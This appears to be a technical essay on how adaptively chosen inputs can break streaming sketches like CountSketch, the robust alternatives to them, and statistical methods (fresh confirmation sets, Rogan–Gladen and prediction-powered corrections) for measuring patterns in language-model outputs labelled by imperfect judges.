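According to *Tricking the Hashing Trick* (Cohen, Nelson and colleagues, 2022), no other estimator can do much better. The paper's attack works on any estimator that usually reports heavy hitters and rarely reports absent items. Each input has one common item, with a randomly chosen count, and a random tail. If the estimator reports the item, the tail is slightly more likely to have raised the item's estimated count. The attack adds the tails from inputs where the estimator reported the item and subtracts the tails from the other inputs.

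The number of inputs needed to make an estimator fail depends on how much each report reveals. Let ℓ be the number of rows, and let c be the correlation between the report and the direction in which the tail pushed the estimate. After r inputs, the bias is proportional to cr/√ℓ, while the noise is proportional to √r. The bias overtakes the noise when r exceeds about ℓ/c². An estimator that reveals the direction fairly reliably has a constant c and fails after about ℓ inputs. Every correct estimator has a c of at least about 1/√ℓ, so all are vulnerable after about ℓ² inputs.

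The attack produces an input that has no common items but whose sketch looks like that of an input with one. *Tricking the Hashing Trick* doesn't rule out a specialised estimator that handles this input correctly. Inputs with few distinct items are safe, because CountSketch can recover their counts exactly.

Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, prove a similar limit for estimating √F₂, the square root of the sum of squared counts. Their result covers every linear sketch, one whose counters are fixed weighted sums of the items' counts. At a constant level of accuracy, an attack can make a sketch with k counters fail after about k² queries, apart from a logarithmic factor. This holds even if the program that reads the sketch has unlimited computing power and was designed with knowledge of the attack, so better ways of reading the same counters can't provide lasting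 protection.

### Why random sampling survives

A program can keep a random subset of a stream instead of a sketch, and count the items in the subset exactly. Reservoir sampling keeps a subset of fixed size k by storing the first k items, then storing each later item i with probability k/i in place of a random item in the subset. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) shows that a slightly larger subset remains reliable even if the source has access to its contents at all times.

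Sampling can fail for some purposes, such as estimating a median. Suppose a program uses a simpler scheme that keeps each number with a fixed probability. A source that sees which numbers were kept can always send one that is larger than every number kept so far and smaller than every number discarded. The program ends up with the smallest numbers in the stream, so its estimate of the median is badly wrong. But each choice halves the remaining range, so the numbers need about as many binary digits as the stream has items. The labels and short phrases in model outputs have far fewer possible values than this attack requires.

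For any one item, choosing the stream adaptively gives the source little advantage, because the program decides at random whether to keep an item only after the item has arrived. The union bound extends this to all possible items. If there are U of them, every item's share of the subset is within ε of its share of the stream, with probability at least 1 − δ, when the subset has size

k ≥ 2[ln U + ln(2/δ)] / ε².

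If the stream is fixed in advance, a constant can replace ln U. The table gives the sizes for ε = 1 percentage point and δ = 5%.

| Possible items | Subset size |
|---|---|
| One item chosen in advance | 74,000 |
| The 5,003 patterns in the running example | 244,000 |
| One million labels | 350,000 |
| All five-word runs from a 50,000-word vocabulary | 1.16 million |

These sizes are sufficient but may be larger than necessary. They are too large to help with the 10,000 outputs in the running example, but small compared with billions of phrases. The subset represents only the stream it came from, so a tester who steered the prompts still has to weight the results.

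### Switching sketches and hiding their randomness

Reservoir sampling is hard to attack because it makes a new random choice for every item, whereas an ordinary sketch makes all its random choices at the start. Sketch switching, one of the repairs that Ben-Eliezer and colleagues propose, replaces the sketch before the source can learn much about it:

1. The program starts several sketches with independent hash functions and adds every item to all of them.
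2. It publishes an estimate from one sketch, rounded to the nearest power of 1 + α.
3. When the rounded estimate changes, the program publishes the new value, retires that sketch and moves on to the next.

While the published value stays the same, it gives the source almost no new information about the sketch in use. Once the value changes, the program never uses that sketch again.

The number of sketches needed is the flip number, which is the maximum number of times the true value can change by a factor of 1 + α. This number is fairly small for a quantity that only grows. Rising from one to a billion takes about 217 increases of 10%, or about 2,080 increases of 1%. For heavy hitters measured against √F₂, an optimised version of the method increases the memory by a factor of about 1/ε, ignoring smaller terms. Deterministic algorithms are no substitute, because for this threshold they need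 memory of at least about the square root of the number of possible items.

A second method in the same paper keeps only one sketch but makes its chance of failure extremely small. The program rounds its reports, so only a limited number of report sequences are possible. A union bound then limits the chance that the sketch fails on any of the streams the source would produce in response to those sequences.

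*Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) reduces the number of sketches from about λ to about √λ, where λ is the flip number. It uses differential privacy to protect the sketches' random choices instead of people's data. The program keeps publishing the same value until enough of the sketches' estimates disagree with it, then publishes a noisy median of all the estimates. This limits how much any one sketch can affect a report, so the reports reveal little to the source about any sketch's random choices.

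The method also adds logarithmic factors, which can outweigh the saving when λ is small. For a stream of a billion items with α = 10%, δ = 5% and all constants set to 1, its formula gives roughly 660 sketches, compared with 217 for plain switching. By the same rough estimate, it needs fewer sketches than plain switching only if the value can change more than about 2,000 times.

A company that acts on its reports once a day can use fewer resources by starting a new sketch with new hash functions each morning and keeping the results private until that sketch is complete. Nothing anyone does in response to a report can then affect the sketch that produced it. But the company can no longer add the tables from different days, because they use different hash functions. To cover a week, it has to look up each phrase in seven sketches and add the estimates.

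### Streams with removals

Removing items makes robustness much harder. If a source repeatedly adds one item to an empty stream and then removes it, the number of distinct items keeps switching between zero and one. The flip number is then as large as the number of updates, m, and even the method based on differential privacy needs about √m memory.

In *Adversarially Robust Streaming via Dense–Sparse Trade-offs*, Ben-Eliezer, Eden and Onak (2021) noticed that values can change this quickly only when few items remain. Their algorithm stores exact counts in that case and uses robust sketches otherwise. This reduces the memory for estimating F₂ from about m^(1/2) to m^(2/5), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a billion updates (m = 10⁹), those values are about 32,000 and 4,000.

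*Adversarially Robust Dense-Sparse Tradeoffs via Heavy-Hitters* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2024) reduces the memory much further for heavy hitters measured against the total count, the threshold used in most of the earlier examples. The method uses a deterministic algorithm that allows removals, and its memory grows only with powers of log m and 1/ε.

*Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives algorithms that estimate F₂ and find heavy hitters measured against √F₂, even when items can be removed and the source is adaptive. Their memory grows only with powers of log n and 1/ε, where n is the number of possible items. Under the same conditions, a linear sketch needs a number of counters proportional to n just to estimate F₂ to within a constant factor. Researchers had widely believed that every other algorithm would need as much memory.

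The main idea is to start new sketches during the stream. Let z be the list of all items' counts when a new sketch starts, and let q be the changes since then. The sum of squared counts is now

‖z + q‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖q‖² + 2⟨z, q⟩,

where the last term measures how much the old counts and the new changes overlap. If it is small, the program can estimate ‖z‖² from the old sketch and ‖q‖² from the new one, and add the results.

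If the overlap is large, that sum is wrong, and the program uses the old sketch to detect the error. The error also shows that z is partly aligned with q, so the program can use q to improve a running guess at z. Each correction removes at least a fraction ε² of the squared distance between the guess and z. The program therefore needs only about log(n)/ε² corrections, so information about the old sketch can reach the source only a few times.

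Two further papers from 2026 build on this method. *Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends it to estimating entropy and the number of distinct items, both to any chosen accuracy. It also proves that, for a large class of measures, a small linear sketch for fixed streams exists if and only if a small robust algorithm does, though the accuracy may differ.

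*Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the memory for F₂ from about 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε², a factor of 10,000 at ε = 1%. Apart from powers of log n, this matches the memory needed for a stream fixed in advance. The improvement applies only to F₂, not to finding heavy hitters. All these bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they don't show whether the algorithms would save memory on a stream of realistic length.

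### Ordinary feedback

The theorems cover the worst case, a source that picks samples to make the sketch fail. A company that filters its model's outputs isn't trying to do that, so the number of queries in an attack doesn't reliably predict how soon ordinary feedback would cause errors.

The concern about ordinary feedback rests mainly on examples. In *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, a 2026 monograph, Woodruff and Zhou describe recommendation systems, where users' reactions to one list shape the data used to produce the next. They argue that small dependencies can build up over many harmless interactions. Hassidim and colleagues give the example of a large system in which two supposedly separate parts affect each other. These examples show how feedback can arise without an attacker, but they don't measure how much error it causes.

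Cohen, Lyu and colleagues argue that parts of their attack could occur in routine use. In the attack, only the final input depends on earlier reports, and a system could naturally combine inputs that share a common item. But the attack also relies on items close to the reporting threshold, so the researchers expect the sketch to be more robust if every item is either very common or far from common. Their simulations tested the deliberate attack but did not test routine use.

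Filtering could make such borderline items matter. Suppose 40 phrases each have a share of exactly 1%, and a company suppresses every phrase that CountSketch estimates to be above 1%. Collisions raise the estimates of about 20 phrases and lower the rest, so the filter removes only those 20. If the company keeps the same hash functions and the other outputs stay much the same, the sketch will probably underestimate the remaining phrases again. The company then gets an almost empty list, even though about 20 of the phrases are still there.

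To check for this, the company can run a second sketch with its own hash functions and keep its results out of every decision. The stream then doesn't depend on those hash functions, so the ordinary guarantee still applies. Once someone acts on one of the second sketch's results, that independence starts to weaken, and the company should replace the sketch with a new one.

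## How can a pattern noticed in the samples be measured without bias?

To measure a newly noticed pattern, an analyst should write down its definition, label a fresh set of samples, and use some human labels to correct for the labeller's mistakes. The samples need to be fresh because a pattern defined by looking at some samples fits them better than it fits new ones. For a rare pattern, the bias from either this selection effect or labelling mistakes can be larger than the pattern's true share of samples.

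### Discovery and confirmation

The most common pattern in a sample tends to look more common than it is, and defining the pattern after looking makes this worse. Suppose an analyst notices several stories in which a lighthouse keeper finds a letter, and must decide whether a diary or a telegram also counts. The analyst will probably choose a definition that includes the stories that prompted the idea. Correcting for the number of patterns can't fix this, because nobody knows how many definitions the analyst might have written. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026) gives the classical rule that the description of a hypothesis should be independent of the data used to test it.

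The simplest way to follow the rule is to split the data:

1. Read a discovery set and propose patterns by any method, including clustering transcripts.
2. Write a definition of each pattern that covers borderline cases, and fix the labeller's instructions.
3. Label a confirmation set that played no part in the first two steps.
4. Correct the results for the number of patterns tested.

The samples used to measure a pattern should come from different prompts than the samples in which it was noticed. Otherwise, the measurement only shows how common the pattern is on the original prompts.

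Suppose a team wants to know what has changed in a new model. Each pattern it is considering had a share of 5% in a very large set of old outputs. In 1,000 new outputs, a pattern whose share hasn't changed has about a 4% chance of appearing at least 63 times, which would be significant at the 5% level for a pattern chosen in advance. If the team tests 1,000 unchanged patterns, nearly 40 will pass by chance. Say that 39 do, and that one more pattern, whose share really has risen to 9%, also passes, making 40 candidates.

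The team then draws 1,000 fresh outputs. The 39 unchanged patterns had an average share of about 6.6% in the discovery set, but average about 5% in the new one. Some may still pass a second test by chance, so the team applies a Bonferroni correction and tests each pattern at a significance level of 5%/40, or 0.125%.

| Test on the fresh outputs | Occurrences needed | Chance that any unchanged pattern passes | Chance that the real change passes |
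|---|---|---|---|
| Each pattern at 5% | 63 | 78% | 99.9% |
| Each pattern at 0.125% | 73 | 4% | 97% |

*The third column assumes that the patterns occur independently.*

The stricter test can miss smaller changes. A pattern that had risen only to 7% would pass 38% of the time, but about 99% of the time with 4,000 fresh outputs.

A short list of candidates also reduces the number of samples needed to show that a pattern is a heavy hitter. In the running example, pattern C needed about 2,600 samples to clear the 1% threshold when the intervals covered all 5,003 possible patterns. When the intervals cover only 40 candidates, it needs about 1,400 fresh samples.

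### Questions that depend on earlier answers

If the analyst adjusts a definition after seeing its results on the confirmation set, the new definition should be measured on fresh outputs, because it may fit the old ones by chance.

Suppose half of 1,000 agent runs failed, for reasons unrelated to anything the analyst measures. The analyst checks 100 irrelevant traits, each present in half of the runs, such as whether the transcript has an even number of words. By chance, each trait is slightly more common in either the failed or the successful runs. The analyst then predicts each run's outcome by majority vote, counting the presence or absence of each trait as a vote for the outcome it was more often found with. On these 1,000 runs, the vote is right about 60% of the time, which is six standard errors above the 50% expected on new runs. The first 100 measurements were all close to the truth,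 but the 101st, the accuracy of the vote, was badly wrong because the vote was built from the first 100 and tested on the same runs.

This problem is called adaptive data analysis. An analyst asks k questions, each about the share of outputs with some property, and chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The analyst wants every answer to be within α of the population share. Gribelyuk and colleagues compare several approaches and add a new one in a November 2026 preprint.

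| Approach | Samples needed, roughly | For k = 100 and α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix all questions in advance | log k/α² | 1,800 |
| Draw fresh samples for each question | k/α² | 40,000 |
| Classical private mechanism | √k/α² | 4,000 |
| New mechanism | √k/α + 1/α² | 600 |

These formulas show how the number of samples grows, but they omit constants and most logarithms, so the last column is not suitable for planning a study. For example, its number for fixing the questions in advance is three times the one for the new mechanism, even though fixing them in advance is the easiest case. With Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound at 95% confidence, the first approach takes about 1,700 samples and the second about 166,000. The preprint multiplies the new mechanism's formula by an unspecified power of a logarithm that is about 11 here. If the power were two, 600 samples would become more than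 75,000.

The classical mechanism uses differential privacy, adding noise to each answer so that the analyst can't easily fit later questions to individual samples. The noise has to grow with √k, which is why √k appears in the formula.

The new mechanism divides the samples into blocks and answers from the first block, giving some samples more weight than others. It privately compares each block's answer with the next block's and adjusts the weights if the two answers differ too much. The last block always weights its samples equally. Blocks near the end need fewer corrections, so they reveal less about their samples. Ignoring logarithms, answering up to 1/α² questions (400 at α = 0.05) takes about as many samples as answering one. Known lower bounds nearly match the formula, so little improvement is possible.

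*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) describes a choice between fresh data for every question and sophisticated private algorithms. Working in rounds is often easier than either. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) defines a round as a batch of questions that don't depend on each other's answers. If the analyst asks the 100 questions in five rounds and draws fresh samples for each round, the same Hoeffding calculation gives a total of about 8,300 samples instead of 166,000. Private mechanisms are more useful when the analyst can't get new samples, for example because the provider has retired the model.

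### How labeller error distorts a share

A labeller is the model or classifier that decides whether an output shows a pattern. Its sensitivity is the fraction of outputs with the pattern that it flags, and its specificity is the fraction of outputs without the pattern that it leaves unflagged.

Suppose 2% of outputs have a pattern, and the labeller has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. Of 10,000 outputs, 200 have the pattern, and the labeller flags 180 of them. It also wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,800, or 294. The reported share is 474 in 10,000, or 4.7%, and most of the flagged outputs don't have the pattern. This happens even though the labeller labels about 97% of outputs correctly.

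If the labeller has the same error rates for every pattern, the running example looks like this:

| Pattern | True share | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 29.1% |
| B | 8% | 10.0% |
| C | 2% | 4.7% |
| A pattern that never occurs | 0% | 3.0% |

At φ = 1%, every pattern the analyst tests would look like a heavy hitter, whether or not it exists.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the analyst knows the error rates, the calculation can be reversed. Let θ be the true share, r the reported share, s the sensitivity and t the specificity. The reported share is the sum of the correct and the false flags:

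r = sθ + (1 − t)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (r + t − 1)/(s + t − 1).

In the example, the formula gives (0.0474 − 0.03)/0.87 = 0.02, the true share. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge other models' answers and adds confidence intervals.

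The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that flags outputs with and without the pattern equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the other numbers, so the correction works badly for poor labellers.

The correction can also give impossible results. The corrected share is negative if the reported share is below the false positive rate, and above 100% if the reported share exceeds the sensitivity. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracies were above 100%, and for 28 of them the whole confidence interval was too. The paper treats these values as a sign that the correction had failed.

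A reported share of zero is also unreliable if nobody has measured the judge's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught about a fifth of the known problem patterns in customer transactions. It concludes that a reported rate of 0% can't put any limit on the true rate without independent human data.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference estimates the machine labeller's average error directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. People label a random subset of the outputs, and the analyst calculates how much the labeller's share of flagged outputs exceeds the human share on that subset. The analyst then subtracts this difference from the labeller's share on the full set. For example, if the labeller flags 4.74% of 10,000 outputs, and on another 500 it flags 24 (4.8%) while people find the pattern in 10 (2.0%), the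 difference is 2.8 points and the corrected share is 1.94%.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the machine labels count:

estimate = human share + λ × (machine share on the large set − machine share on the human-labelled set).

Setting λ = 0 ignores the machine labels, and setting λ = 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine labels are biased. The best λ depends on how closely the machine and human labels agree.

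Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the variance of each method in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. For the 2% pattern, with 10,000 machine-labelled outputs and 500 labelled by both, their formulas give the following approximate margins.

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | ±1.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±1.6 points |
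| PPI++, λ = 0.36 | ±1.0 point |

Two of the three corrections give less precise estimates than using the human labels alone. PPI++ does better, but the 10,000 machine labels improve precision only about as much as 230 extra human labels would. Rare patterns are hard to measure because even a fairly good labeller produces more false flags than true ones.

The human-labelled outputs should be a random sample of the outputs being measured, and the analyst shouldn't use them to write the labeller's instructions. If the analyst rewrites the instructions until the labeller matches 500 human labels, its error rates on those 500 will be lower than on the other outputs. This is selection bias again, and the analyst can correct for it by measuring the error rates on a fresh set of human labels.

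Reusing old human labels is risky too. Suppose the 500 labels came from last month, when the pattern's share was 10%. The labeller's average error on those samples would be 1.7 points instead of 2.7, so prediction-powered inference would give about 3% instead of 2%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 2%, because its correction depends only on the labeller's sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, but it works only if those two rates haven't changed.

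Both methods need to be modified if people use earlier results to choose which outputs to label. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work on prediction-powered evaluation assumes a fixed sampling scheme, though recent extensions allow adaptive sampling.

### Tests on language-model judges

Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen method on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They used human votes on 10% of the comparisons to correct GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on the rest. Across six models, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time.

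None of the seven judges they tested there was accurate enough to beat using the human labels alone. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both when the true share is 50%, and about 98% when it is 2%. GPT-4.1-mini met the standard on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether a judge is accurate enough depends on the task as well as the judge.

Chen and colleagues compared the corrections on 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena votes for each of three pairs of models, again with human labels for 10%. Without correction, the 90% intervals for some pairs never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for the original method and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. But the usual formula, applied to the 41 to 49 human labels alone, gives intervals about 23 to 26 points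 wide. So although PPI++ was the best of these corrections, the study doesn't show that the machine labels were worth using.

In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) found a clearer benefit in a test of search rankings at Amazon. Adding judgments by Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 human annotations reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as adding 18 more human annotations would. With very few human labels, though, *Regression for the Mean* (2024) found that the method sometimes did worse than using the human labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating how many human labels are needed.

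### When error rates differ between models

A correction based on error rates measured on one model can be wrong for another. Suppose a pattern has a share of 2% in both an old and a new model, but the labeller's specificity falls from 97% on the old model to 95% on the new one, perhaps because of a change in style. The labeller flags 6.7% of the new model's samples, and correcting with the old error rates gives 4.3%, so the pattern appears to have doubled even though its share hasn't changed.

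Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with Youden's J values of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
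| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, human labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the comparison much worse, and the confidence intervals excluded zero, which made the wrong answer look certain. PPI++ got the direction right but greatly overstated the lead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. These checks would have revealed a problem here, but they aren't enough on their own. On mathematics questions, where the models were almost tied, the checks looked acceptable, but the shared correction still found a significant difference.

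In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested whether the problem affects ordinary updates. Three judges assessed code written by 35 versions of a coding agent for 250 tasks, and Li compared their verdicts with the results of running the code's tests. Correcting a new version's score with error rates from the previous version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges' errors also changed systematically, because they accepted more of the failed code from more capable agents. Test results aren't a perfect standard, and independent human review of the code is still pending.

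The safest remedy is to collect human labels for both models on the same tasks. A judge may add little to these labels. In Li's data, with 80 labelled tasks, the judge narrowed the interval for the difference between versions by only 5%.

### When human labels disagree

All these corrections assume that the human labels are correct. If a pattern appears in 2% of outputs and annotators miss a fifth of those cases but make no other mistakes, a perfectly executed correction will give 1.6%. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or have a set procedure for resolving disagreements. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports large disagreements between groups of annotators over individual items, so the corrected share can depend on who did the labelling.

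*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes having an expert review some of the human labels. In the paper's simulations, two people label about 10% of the outputs, and an expert decides the correct label for 10% to 25% of those. The expert's decisions correct the human labels, which then correct the machine labels. This reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels, provided the ordinary human labels contained useful information.

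The expert can review disagreements at a higher rate, but must also review a random selection of cases where the two people agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. The analyst has to know each case's chance of review to weight it correctly. For a subjective pattern, such as whether a story is clichéd, the result is still only the share that this expert would find under the written definition.
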